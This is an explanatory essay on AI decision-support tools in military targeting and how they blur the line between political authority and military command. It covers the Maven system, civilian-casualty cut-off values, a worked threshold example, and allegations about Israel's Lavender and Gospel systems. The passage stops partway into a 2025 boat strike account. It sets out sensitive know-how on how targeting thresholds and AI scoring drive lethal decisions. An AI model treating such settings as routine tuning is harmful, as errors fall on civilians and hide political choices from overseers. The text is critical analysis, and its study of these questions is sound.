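# AI decision tools in defence and the line between political authority and military command

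## What separates political authority from military command?

Democracies divide decisions about armed force between politicians and officers. Elected leaders and the civilians they appoint hold political authority, which means they decide whether and why to use force, and within what limits. Officers hold military command, the legal authority to direct forces in carrying out those decisions. Civilian control means that the armed forces are subordinate to political authority. Many armed forces now use AI-based decision support systems, software that gathers data and offers assessments, targets or options to a person who decides. The output of these systems involves both military and political judgments. A ranked list of targets, for example, depends on a commander's plan and on someone's view of what the war is for and how many civilian deaths that purpose can justify.

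### One order and its parts

The American attack on Iran in February 2026 is a recent example of the division. General Dan Caine, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the sequence to reporters two days later (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). At 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, received President Trump's final order through the Secretary of War: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." Major strikes began at 1:15 the next morning, and the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

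The decision to attack was political, and so were the aims Secretary Pete Hegseth listed: to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and to keep it from acquiring a nuclear weapon. How the attack unfolded was a military matter, with cyber and space units moving first to blind Iranian sensors and the commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, then adjusting his plan as damage reports came in. Caine explained that if Cooper wanted more forces, the military would draw up options and the Secretary and the President would choose.

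Other parts are harder to classify as political or military. Hegseth said that the President set the tempo of operations, which might seem like a commander's job. Caine said that the daylight timing followed a "trigger event" carried out by Israeli forces. This was a tactical opening, but it also publicly tied the United States to an ally's operation.

By comparison, the President's order for the June 2025 raid on Iran's nuclear programme covered three sites, as Hegseth and Caine described it in Iran Watch's transcript *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). Officers worked out the decoy flight over the Pacific, the refuelling and the release of 14 heavy bombs. Choosing three targets more or less amounts to setting the policy, and a president can do it in person. He cannot plausibly look at each of 1,000 targets in a day, so he has to govern through general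 instructions, and whoever applies them gains influence over what the war becomes. Both transcripts are good evidence for the formal path of an order, but they record officials praising their own operation within days of it, so they are poor evidence for who shaped the options before the President chose.

### Chains of command

In the United States, section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets the chain of command. It runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and from the Secretary to the combatant commander, a senior officer who leads forces from several services in one region or function. (Secretary Hegseth uses the secondary title "Secretary of War" under a September 2025 executive order.) The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs may pass orders along but has no command authority.

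The Secretary of Defense is a civilian within the military chain of command, so being a civilian does not rule out being in command in the American system. The U.S. Code section *Secretary of Defense* requires the President to appoint someone from civilian life. A former regular officer must have been out of active duty for at least seven years, and a former general or admiral for at least ten. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Restrictions Relating to Prior Military Service of the Secretary of Defense* (2016) noted that Congress can suspend that rule for a named person. Congress did so for James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021.

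Section 164 gives a combatant commander wide powers to direct every aspect of military operations, organise and employ forces as the commander "considers necessary", and assign command functions to subordinates. These powers apply "unless otherwise directed by the President or the Secretary of Defense". The section also requires the Secretary to ensure that commanders have enough authority to command effectively. Congress therefore set a default boundary between political authority and military command that a president may lawfully move at any time, though the statute favours leaving commanders discretion.

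Britain has no equivalent statute for the decision to fight. The Prime Minister may order military action without a vote under the royal prerogative, a power derived from the Crown, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* (2024). The Prime Minister's dependence on the House of Commons restrains this power. According to UK Parliament's summary, a 2019 committee report said that the use of the prerogative rests on the government's ability to command the confidence of the House. In 2011 the government also accepted a convention that MPs should have the chance to debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. In 2013 the Commons rejected intervention in Syria by 285 votes to 272, and the Hansard Society recounts that no British action followed.

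Governments have applied the convention loosely. Theresa May's government struck Syrian chemical weapons facilities in 2018 without a vote. British forces struck the Houthis in Yemen in January 2024 without prior debate, although the Institute for Government judged the action premeditated because officials had been considering it for days. The *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill*, a private member's bill in the UK Parliament's 2024–26 session, would have made parliamentary approval a legal requirement, including for other countries' use of British bases.

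Even a single drone strike can cross a limit that legislators have set on a war. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan in Syria. The Commons had approved force against ISIL in Iraq but had expressly not approved airstrikes in Syria, according to the parliamentary account in the ICRC's *The Government's Policy on the Use of Drones for Targeted Killings*. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament about the strike on 7 September, some two weeks later, and justified it as self-defence.

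The British arrangement also differs from the American one on the military side, because the American counterpart of Britain's Chief of the Defence Staff commands nobody. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *How Defence works* (2010), the Defence Secretary answers to the Prime Minister and Parliament, and the Chief of the Defence Staff directs military operations. Forces News reported that, since a defence review in 2025, the Chief has also commanded the heads of the army, navy and air force.

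NATO has no single political superior at all. Its member governments decide together in the North Atlantic Council, by consensus and without voting, so one government can hold up an operation. NATO's own account of its crisis procedure describes a series of political gates:

1. The Council asks its political and military committees to assess the crisis, and asks the Supreme Allied Commander Europe for a response strategy.
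2. It issues an initiating directive, which permits formal planning for the option it has chosen.
3. The commander submits a concept of operations and then a full operations plan for approval.
4. The Council issues an execution directive. Until then the commander may not deploy forces.

Once an operation is running, the Council normally reviews it twice a year. Political control in the alliance is therefore strong before the fighting but rather slow during it, and much of it consists of documents that governments approved before they knew what would happen. These arrangements also rely on elected governments. China's armed forces, by contrast, answer to the Communist Party, and Russia's answer to a president whom parliament does little to check.

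### Levels, rules and loops

Military doctrine sorts decisions into three levels. At the strategic level, leaders set national aims and commit resources to them. At the operational level, commanders design campaigns that connect those aims to the fighting. At the tactical level, units fight individual engagements. In the Iran campaign, ending the missile threat was a strategic aim, the order in which Cooper attacked air defences and launch sites was operational, and a Patriot battery shooting down an incoming missile was tactical.

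The levels describe the scope of a decision, and a decision at any level can be politically important. Giving the top level to politicians and the other two to officers therefore does not quite work. The Khan strike, for example, was tactical in scale, yet it raised the question of which country Britain was fighting in.

Political limits reach the lower levels of command through rules of engagement and delegation. Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where and against whom forces may use force. Political leaders approve the broad limits, and commanders turn them into instructions that a pilot or gun crew can follow. When Hegseth told reporters that the war on Iran had "no stupid rules of engagement", he was announcing a political choice about those limits. In delegation, a superior passes authority to a subordinate and remains answerable for having done so. In advance delegation,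 the superior gives the authority before the event, for use when set conditions are met, because nobody will have time to ask once, for example, a battery is under missile attack.

Automation adds a second set of terms. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action before the system takes it, and a human on the loop if the system acts unless a person stops it. Both terms describe how an operator relates to a machine, but they do not specify who the operator is or what authority that person holds. A government can therefore truthfully promise a human in the loop while a junior officer approves strikes that ministers would have wanted to consider themselves.

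### Three theories of civilian control

If the boundary can move, one needs a way to tell when a shift amounts to a loss of control. Most of the later argument draws on accounts by three American political scientists, who disagree about what the danger is.

Samuel Huntington, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), treated officers as a profession like medicine or law, with special expertise in managing violence. Under his preferred arrangement, "objective control", politicians leave officers free within the military sphere, and officers in return stay out of politics and serve any legitimate government. He contrasted this with "subjective control", under which a civilian group controls the military by drawing it into its own politics. On this view, control fails when a general campaigns for a policy. It also starts to fail when politicians take over professional military judgements, because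 doing so destroys the separation that keeps officers neutral.

The bargain between political leaders and the military has never been entirely stable. In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, published in War on the Rocks, political scientist Risa Brooks recalled General Matthew Ridgway's campaign in the 1950s against President Eisenhower's strategy of massive nuclear retaliation. Ridgway feared that the strategy would end the military's exclusive control over the conduct of war. That control was supposed to keep officers like him out of politics, but he engaged in politics to defend it.

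Eliot Cohen rejected the bargain in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their generals on military detail and sometimes overruled them. He called the right relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak frankly and the politician has the last word. *The New Unequal Dialogue* (Echevarria, 2020) explains the reasoning. War is mainly political, so policy should prevail in choosing a course of action and in overseeing its execution. Even experienced commanders can offer only opinions, and many have been wrong. For Cohen, then, asking detailed questions about a target list is part of a political leader's job, and a leader who stops asking loses control even if every officer still obeys.

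Echevarria worries that AI will cause exactly this lapse. Once officers can support their advice with machine analysis of large amounts of data, a politician has little to gain by contradicting them and will tend to defer, while formally keeping the final say. He also cites Huntington's warning that democracies may have more to fear from the expert with superior technical knowledge than from an open coup. Echevarria calls his own essay speculative, and it contains no evidence that leaders have yet deferred in this way. His main example concerns the older problem of civilian leaders rejecting military advice. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki told senators that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy dismissed the estimate. Echevarria thinks they were badly wrong. Civilian control was nonetheless intact, because it determines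 who makes the final decision and does not guarantee a good one.

Peter Feaver wrote that civilians have "a right to be wrong", and he built that point into his theory. His *Armed Servants* (2003) borrows the principal–agent model from economics, in which a principal (here, the civilian) hires an agent (the military) who knows more about the work. Officers "work" when they do what the civilian would want if fully informed, and "shirk" when they pursue their own preferences, for example by inflating the cost of an option they dislike, leaking information or delaying. Civilian leaders choose how closely to monitor officers, which takes effort and can hamper the work. Officers weigh what they would gain from having their own way against the chance of being caught and punished. Put very simply, shirking is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the likelihood of punishment multiplied by its severity.

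On this account, leaders can lose control without any visible insubordination if they cannot see, or will not punish, what officers do with their discretion. Brooks expects AI to make this more likely, because civilians will struggle to challenge arguments based on machine outputs that are hard to explain, and may suspect officers of hiding behind the technology. This is also a forecast, though the mechanism is plausible. Officers would face the same difficulty if they understood a contractor's model no better than the minister does.

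Feaver's earlier book, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), dealt with nuclear weapons, where the choice between monitoring and trust is starkest. Leaders want the weapons always to work on a valid order and never to go off without one, but measures that serve one aim tend to damage the other. Under what Feaver called assertive control, civilians control the means of use through devices such as coded locks. This guards against unauthorised use, but an enemy who kills the leaders or cuts their communications may leave the force unable to respond. Under delegative control, officers hold usable weapons and have some authority to fire them. The force can then answer a surprise attack, but there is a greater risk of an accident or a launch that no president wanted. Eisenhower gave certain commanders such authority in advance, in case an attack left no time to reach him. Although this let officers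 make a decision of the greatest political weight, it was a considered political choice, so delegation by itself does not prove that control has failed.

### Merging and its three forms

Political and military command merge when the same person makes both kinds of decision, or when both are made at the same moment or inside the same software, so that nobody can tell them apart any longer. This is different from delegation.

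In upward merging, political leaders take part in operations by picking targets, setting timings or directing units. Hegseth described the June 2025 raid as an operation that "President Trump planned", though he may have meant this as praise rather than a literal description. If Trump did plan the raid, Huntington would count that as an intrusion. Cohen would ask whether the President argued the plan through with his commander or bypassed him. Feaver would call it very close monitoring, which civilians are entitled to do even if it may make the work worse.

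In downward merging, by contrast, officers or machines make politically weighty decisions because there is no time to refer them to political leaders. Brooks imagines the commander of a carrier group telling an AI-enabled system simply to "protect the carrier", an order that would bypass the subordinate commanders who now coordinate the defence. If an aircraft from a country not at war approached, firing on it would be a tactical decision that could start a war. Under such an order, the system might make that decision before any politician knew that one was needed. This is more troubling than Eisenhower's delegation, which was deliberate, because leaders might never notice that they had delegated anything.

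The last form is merging into software, where a policy choice becomes fixed in a system's design or in a threshold setting, such as a required confidence score or a limit on expected civilian deaths. Someone chooses the number once, and the system applies it to every case, perhaps long after the circumstances behind the choice have changed. This fits the three theories badly because they all assume two sides, one political and one military. Cohen's dialogue requires someone to question at the time of the decision. Huntington's bargain depends on a military sphere with a boundary. Brooks points out that military expertise already overlaps with that of commercial technology firms, so the person who best understands the setting may belong to neither side.

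A sceptic will object that the line was never clean, and a lot of history supports this. President Johnson reviewed bombing targets in Vietnam at his Tuesday lunches, and American admirals revolted openly against defence policy in 1949. Even the clear chain of command is fairly recent. The Congressional Research Service describes ambiguities that lasted until a reform act of 1986, which followed failed operations in Iran in 1980 and Beirut in 1983. Some observers blamed those failures on confusion over who was in charge. The Service also calls the tension between civilian control and officers' operational freedom inherent.

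The objection is right that no state has had a pure separation, so there is none to restore. It has less force against a narrower concern about accountability, which is whether an identifiable person or body has to explain a decision and bear its consequences. When Johnson approved a target, he was responsible for the decision, whether or not a president should have been making it. Perhaps no one is similarly responsible for a number in a targeting system. But a ministry can record who chose a setting, when and on whose authority, more exactly than anyone recorded the talk at a presidential lunch. Software can therefore make political decisions easier or harder to trace, depending on whether someone has to sign for the settings.

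## How does an AI-supported strike process work, and where are its political choices?

The settings that involve political choices are part of a procedure that armed forces used long before they had AI. This procedure, the targeting cycle, runs from setting objectives through finding, checking and approving a target to the strike and its assessment. In the American version, guidance comes from the top down and targets from the bottom up, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on joint fires. A commander turns the president's aims into priorities for analysts, who then propose specific buildings, vehicles and people as targets.

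The cycle works at two speeds, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) calls deliberate and dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, staff schedule attacks on known targets in advance. In dynamic targeting, they handle targets that emerge during the current day, using a shorter sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The same legal standards apply to both, although according to the doctrine, officers may know less about a target they attack at short notice.

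### Maven in the targeting cycle

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main decision support system for targeting, and Palantir, an American data company, is its principal contractor. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), list six functions that define a system of this type:

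- **Ingest:** bring data of many kinds into one knowledge base.
- **Generate:** produce information suited to each user's job.
- **Enable:** let users build their own displays and workflows.
- **Automate:** carry out routine steps that follow a decision.
- **Share:** give other authorised users the same picture.
- **Interface:** exchange data directly with older systems, so that nobody has to retype it.

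American doctrine divides the targeting cycle into six phases, and software matters more in some than in others. In the first phase, the commander, guided by the President and the Secretary of Defense, sets objectives and priorities. The commander also sets the criteria for identifying targets, the actions forces may take against them, and who may approve them. Software has its smallest role in this phase, but that may change. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that a headquarters system could feed a commander's guidance and "strategic intent" directly into the programs that draft daily air orders. Someone would then have to translate the stated purpose of a war into ranking criteria that a program can use.

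Target development comes next and relies mostly on ingesting and generating. Analysts treat the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and ask which parts matter most. They open an electronic folder on each candidate target, check the target against the law and the rules of engagement, and nominate it for a ranked list that the commander approves. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how this looks on screen. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around a possible target, and a person confirms or rejects the label. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands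 of detections.

In the third phase, staff match weapons to targets and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. Maven can propose and rank the aircraft or guns within reach, comparing them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can reliably choose weapons and plan a mission's tactics, and would leave that to experienced people.

The commander then decides and assigns forces. Once a person has approved a strike, Maven can send the target data and the order to an artillery unit through the Army's older fire-control system. The unit plans and carries out the attack while other users follow it on the same map. In the final phase, analysts assess the damage, and their findings shape the next target list. Maven also stores these assessments, so it can hold the reason for a strike, the order and the evidence of what the strike hit.

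Much of this saves drudgery. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Yet some of the slower steps also give superiors time to intervene. Planning a day of air attacks takes 72 hours under American doctrine, and staff lock the target list 36 hours before the attacks begin. General Tommy Franks found the delay maddening during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as one of the CSET authors saw at first hand. The authors argue that AI could shorten the cycle and make late changes easier. A commander could then add targets at the last minute, or remove them when a government changes its mind.

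### Maven's spread and the claim of 20 for 2,000

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments, first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS extrapolates to roughly 80,000 from a claim by Palantir, Maven's supplier, that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget.

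All the combatant commands now use Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Planners learned from the war with Iran that they needed better information about their munitions stocks, and the department is adding logistics, readiness and budget data. One system will then hold budget and supply data alongside target lists, although civilian officials and legislators also have a say in budget decisions.

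The best-known claim about Maven is that it allowed 20 people to do the work of 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco wrote that the corps had matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 Iraq war. The corps used roughly 20 people, while that cell had more than 2,000 staff.

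This is good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but weak evidence for a precise ratio. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, kept them anonymous, and attended one development exercise. Probasco withheld details of the system because it was in operational use, and did not say how anyone had measured equal performance. Practice targets do not hide among civilians, as real ones may. Satellites, networks and computers also got better in the twenty years between the two cells, so AI does not account for the whole improvement. Later accounts date the achievement differently, with Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco placing it in 2022 and CSIS tying it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

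The claim also doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven had identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for the corps' human analysts. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises. But Probasco also reported that Army leaders wanted to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people shared that work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

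The journalist Katrina Manson puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media (2026). CSIS also reports a fivefold gain, but its source is an anonymous official in Manson's book, so it does not independently confirm her figures. Processing a target does not mean striking it, but nobody expects a commander to examine 5,000 cases a day personally, so the rules for sorting them become more important.

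### Where policy becomes a setting

Political choices enter the cycle at several points. Published descriptions of Maven do not include its settings, so the middle column below shows the form each choice can take in a similar system.

| Political choice | Possible form in software | Who can change it in American practice |
|---|---|---|
| War aims | Weights that rank some targets above others | The President and Secretary of Defense through strategic guidance; the commander through targeting guidance |
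| Target categories | The kinds of object or person the software looks for, and the score needed to flag one | The commander, who sets identification criteria; in practice also those who select or retrain the models |
| No-strike list | Database entries that block or flag a location | The combatant commander for the region |
| Limit on civilian harm | A maximum number of expected deaths per strike | Until 2018, the military proposed a number and the President and Secretary approved it |
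| Level of approval | A rule that sends certain cases to a superior | The combatant commander normally writes the criteria; the President or Secretary decides the cases that meet them |

Allies disagree about what counts as a target. The United States has a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine because the alliance defines a target more broadly than it does and includes attempts to create psychological effects. A target category can also look technical while determining how a war affects civilians. Fuel refineries and power stations serve both armies and households, so if a program ranks them highly because they supply an air force, its ranking reflects someone's view of how much hardship the war aim justifies.

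No-strike lists protect places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. International law protects many of these places whatever a government prefers, but the rules of engagement can add others, for instance to avoid offending a neighbouring state. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since replaced by a later version, made the regional combatant commander the approving authority. Software could make these lists more reliable. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe planners working from separate copies of spreadsheets and slides, so someone with an old version may attack a place that a colleague has already moved onto the list. A shared database reduces that risk if people keep it up to date.

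The non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the clearest example of policy turned into a number. It was the highest number of expected civilian deaths at which a commander could approve a strike without asking a superior. Retired Air Force Colonel Peter Gersten told the trade publication Defense Daily that its history began on 7 October 2001, when American officers found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar by drone. A military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards. Gersten said Central Command held a conference some months later to agree numbers in advance, so that commanders could answer such objections on the spot.

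The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. It also varied with the target. Gersten recalled a value of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reports that the military worked out the number in secret, and that the President and the Secretary of Defense approved it before it went into the rules of engagement. Formally, elected leaders therefore controlled it. An officer who expected to exceed the limit had to seek approval from higher up, in some cases from the President.

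In practice the appeal could be a formality. Gersten remembered waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do as he saw best. One officer's memory can't establish how the whole command behaved, but it suggests that a rule requiring a superior's approval can stay in force after the superior stops using it as a control.

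The limit's effect also depended on the estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in 2003, said that planners had used old Iraqi census figures, and that without investigations on the ground nobody compared expected deaths with actual ones. If the estimate is too low, a strike can meet a strict limit and still kill many people. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process was rigorous, but that it was generally impractical to produce statistics on how well a particular tool worked.

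Officers and campaigners disagree about whether such limits help. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, said there was strong evidence that lower limits produced better outcomes for civilians. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thought a limit of zero went far beyond what the law required and backfired, because it prolonged the fighting and gave groups like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. The Pentagon dropped the measure from its doctrine in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful. The measure was crude, but dropping it also removed a number that a president had to approve.

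The level of approval determines which strikes political leaders see. American doctrine defines a sensitive target as one for which a planned attack warrants review and approval by the President or the Secretary of Defense. The reasons include a high risk to civilians, diplomatic trouble, environmental damage and public anger. Combatant commanders normally write the criteria, so officers largely decide which decisions are political enough to refer to politicians. This is sensible because a president cannot write detailed rules for every theatre. However, if software applies the criteria, a change in how it estimates civilian harm can also change which strikes reach the President. A strike that the old model put above the threshold may fall below it under the new one, even though nobody has amended the rule.

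### What one threshold can change

Suppose an intelligence service monitors 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. Software gives each person a score, and ten reviewers have eight hours to check everyone who scores above a threshold. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any search for a small group in a large population.

| | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---:|---:|
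| Fighters found | 800 (80%) | 900 (90%) |
| Others wrongly flagged | 495 (0.5%) | 1,980 (2%) |
| Cases to review | 1,295 | 2,880 |
| Fighters as a share of those flagged | 62% | 31% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 1.7 |

The looser setting finds 100 more fighters and wrongly flags 1,485 more people, or about 15 for each extra fighter. The number is this high because 99,000 of the people under surveillance are not fighters, so even a small error rate affects many of them. An official could truthfully tell a minister that the software still classifies 98 per cent of people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would score 99 per cent.

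Human reviewers are meant to catch these errors, but the looser setting makes that harder too. Suppose that under the strict setting they reject 80 per cent of the 495 mistakes, which leaves 99 people wrongly on the list. To keep the number at 99 under the looser setting, they would have to reject 95 per cent of the 1,980 mistakes, with less than half the time for each case. Keeping the original 3.7 minutes per case would take about 22 reviewers instead of ten. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could cause reviewers to miss even more mistakes.

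The effects of the settings also multiply. If the rules permit up to five expected civilian deaths per strike and reviewers approve every case, the strict setting permits at most 6,475 expected civilian deaths in total and the looser one 14,400. The limit per strike is five under both settings, so a minister who had approved that limit might reasonably believe that the policy had not changed.

There can be a case for the looser setting. The extra 100 fighters might be about to attack a town, and the service might only detain or watch the people it flags. How many mistakes a government should accept for each fighter found is a political judgement that statistical skill can't settle. It depends on what will happen to the people on the list and how urgent the threat is.

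American doctrine places identification criteria in the commander's targeting guidance, and the 2015 instruction made combatant commands responsible for the requirements for positively identifying a target. This suggests that an intelligence officer who lowered the threshold to produce more targets would be altering the commander's guidance and ought to have the commander's authority. If the change also altered the level of civilian risk that political leaders had accepted, it should go to them for approval.

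Retraining a model, even for sensible reasons, can change which people it flags while the threshold stays the same. Probasco describes soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises who noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The corps repeated its cycle of development and testing every 90 days. A model's score is also not necessarily a probability. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence, so a required score of 90 does not mean that nine out of ten flagged cases are right. A commander who approves only the threshold may therefore not know whom the system will flag or how often it will be wrong.

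Lawyers have met a similar difficulty without software. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) describe a tendency in abstract discussion to treat the certainty required for an attack as a particular threshold, at which a commander is "certain enough". A decision support system can turn that threshold into a number, and apply the same number to a lone vehicle in a desert and a man in a crowded block of flats.

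### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is the closest real case, though much of the evidence comes from anonymous officers. A system called Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have acknowledged using it and say it produces recommendations for human analysts to check. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that a targeting system had generated 100 targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 fighting, and that the army had previously produced about 50 a year there.

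Lavender concerns people, and its role is in dispute. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the system scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they were militants, and that at its peak it marked as many as 37,000. According to the officers, the threshold varied, and the list grew when the army defined a Hamas operative broadly enough to include police and civil defence workers. They also said that superiors pressed for more targets, and one said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it had too few.

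The officers also said that the army had approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding about 90 per cent of the identifications correct. This is the share of flagged people who belonged to the group, and in the invented example it was 62 per cent under the strict setting. If the sample was representative, a 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 mistakes. One officer said that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man.

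Abraham's sources said that in the early weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times supported part of this in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that an order from Israel's military leadership on 7 October had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk five, and only rarely ten or more. The order changed both the limit and the rank of the officers who could use it.

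The IDF denied Abraham's central claims. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that it used no AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom forces could attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm in each case. It also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but said that its forces had followed the law.

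Part of the disagreement is about what counts as identifying a militant. The army may see a database that combines sources and ranks people as a filing system, while the officer at the end of the process may see it as a target list. The factual dispute is whether analysts made a real decision between the ranking and the strike. Outside investigators have not been able to inspect the system or its logs, so the 37,000 names, the 90 per cent sample and the 20-second reviews remain allegations. The evidence for the looser civilian-harm limits is stronger, because two investigations reached similar figures. Both trace the limits to the army, so it remains unclear how far ministers had approved the numbers or understood what they implied.

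### Ukraine's points for confirmed hits

Ukraine has a more open way of turning government priorities into numbers. Drone units submit video of their strikes, and officials award points for each confirmed hit. Units exchange the points for drones and other equipment through an online market run by Brave1, a government defence technology body. Politico reported in 2025 that destroying a tank earned 40 points and killing a soldier earned six. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, told the Guardian that by November 2025 the government had doubled the reward for killing an infantryman to 12 points. Russia was by then relying heavily on small groups of infantry.

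After the change, local commanders still chose their targets, but those who favoured the targets the government valued most could expect more equipment. A civilian minister outside the operational chain of command therefore helped steer fire across the whole front. This is a mild form of upward merging, since political leaders influence tactical choices without making each one. The arrangement also has the usual faults of a bonus scheme. Soldiers told the BBC in 2025 that some units competed for credit or hit vehicles that were already out of action.

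AI plays a smaller part in the points scheme than the comparison with Lavender might suggest. People set the point values and, in the published accounts, check the footage. When the points for a Russian infantryman doubled, a minister explained the change to a newspaper. Units may find targets with the help of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group with Gospel and Lavender while noting substantial differences between them. Some drones also use AI to steer themselves on the final approach after a pilot has selected a target. The scheme would work without Delta or AI steering, because it needs only video, a database and a list of point values.

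## What changes when political leaders see what commanders see and use AI advice?

Fedorov steered Ukraine's drone crews by changing what a hit was worth, and left the choice of target to them. Other political leaders have picked targets themselves, and the best-known case predates this software. When the United States began its sustained bombing of North Vietnam in 1965, President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers met at Tuesday lunches to review lists from the Joint Chiefs and decide which bridges, depots and power stations pilots could attack. Johnson had a political reason for this. China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border, and he feared that a strike in the wrong place could bring it into the Vietnam War too.

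Many officers thought this was a bad way to run a campaign. None of them attended the lunches regularly until late 1967, after a Senate subcommittee had heard the generals' complaints and sided with them. Still, Johnson had less control than his reputation suggests. He could forbid a target, but he couldn't watch the attack or give the pilot an order. He worked from papers staff had prepared and learned the results from reports that arrived after the raid.

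### Live video and the tactical general

Drone video removed that limit. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching footage from a Predator drone above a compound. The general saw armed men come and go, decided the compound was a legitimate target, ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb. Singer calls such an officer a "tactical general", a senior commander who uses live networks to make decisions that used to belong to people several ranks below.

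The general had a decent argument, since he knew his own intentions better than any subordinate could and would have to answer for the strike if it killed civilians. Singer objected that nobody was doing the general's own job in the meantime, because the junior officers he bypassed could not take over his strategic decisions. This objection is stronger for a minister, because a deputy can run a headquarters for two hours but very few people have the right to decide whether a war should go on.

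Live video also made commanders overconfident. During a battle in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. Major Louis Bello, who coordinated fire support in that battle, said people following the video tended to "neglect what you can't see".

Singer relied on interviews, many of them with officers he did not name, so his examples show that the habit existed but not how common it was. His examples also concern generals, while others predicted, to him or in print, that politicians would do the same. Bing West, a retired marine, expected a president to ask soon why he needed 20 links in the chain of command. Michael Wynne, a former Secretary of the Air Force, said it would be like taking Johnson "all the way down into the foxhole".

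### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025 the American defence secretary watched a strike live. US forces attacked a speedboat that had left Venezuela the night before, and killed all 11 people aboard. It was the first attack in the Trump administration's campaign against boats it accused of smuggling drugs.

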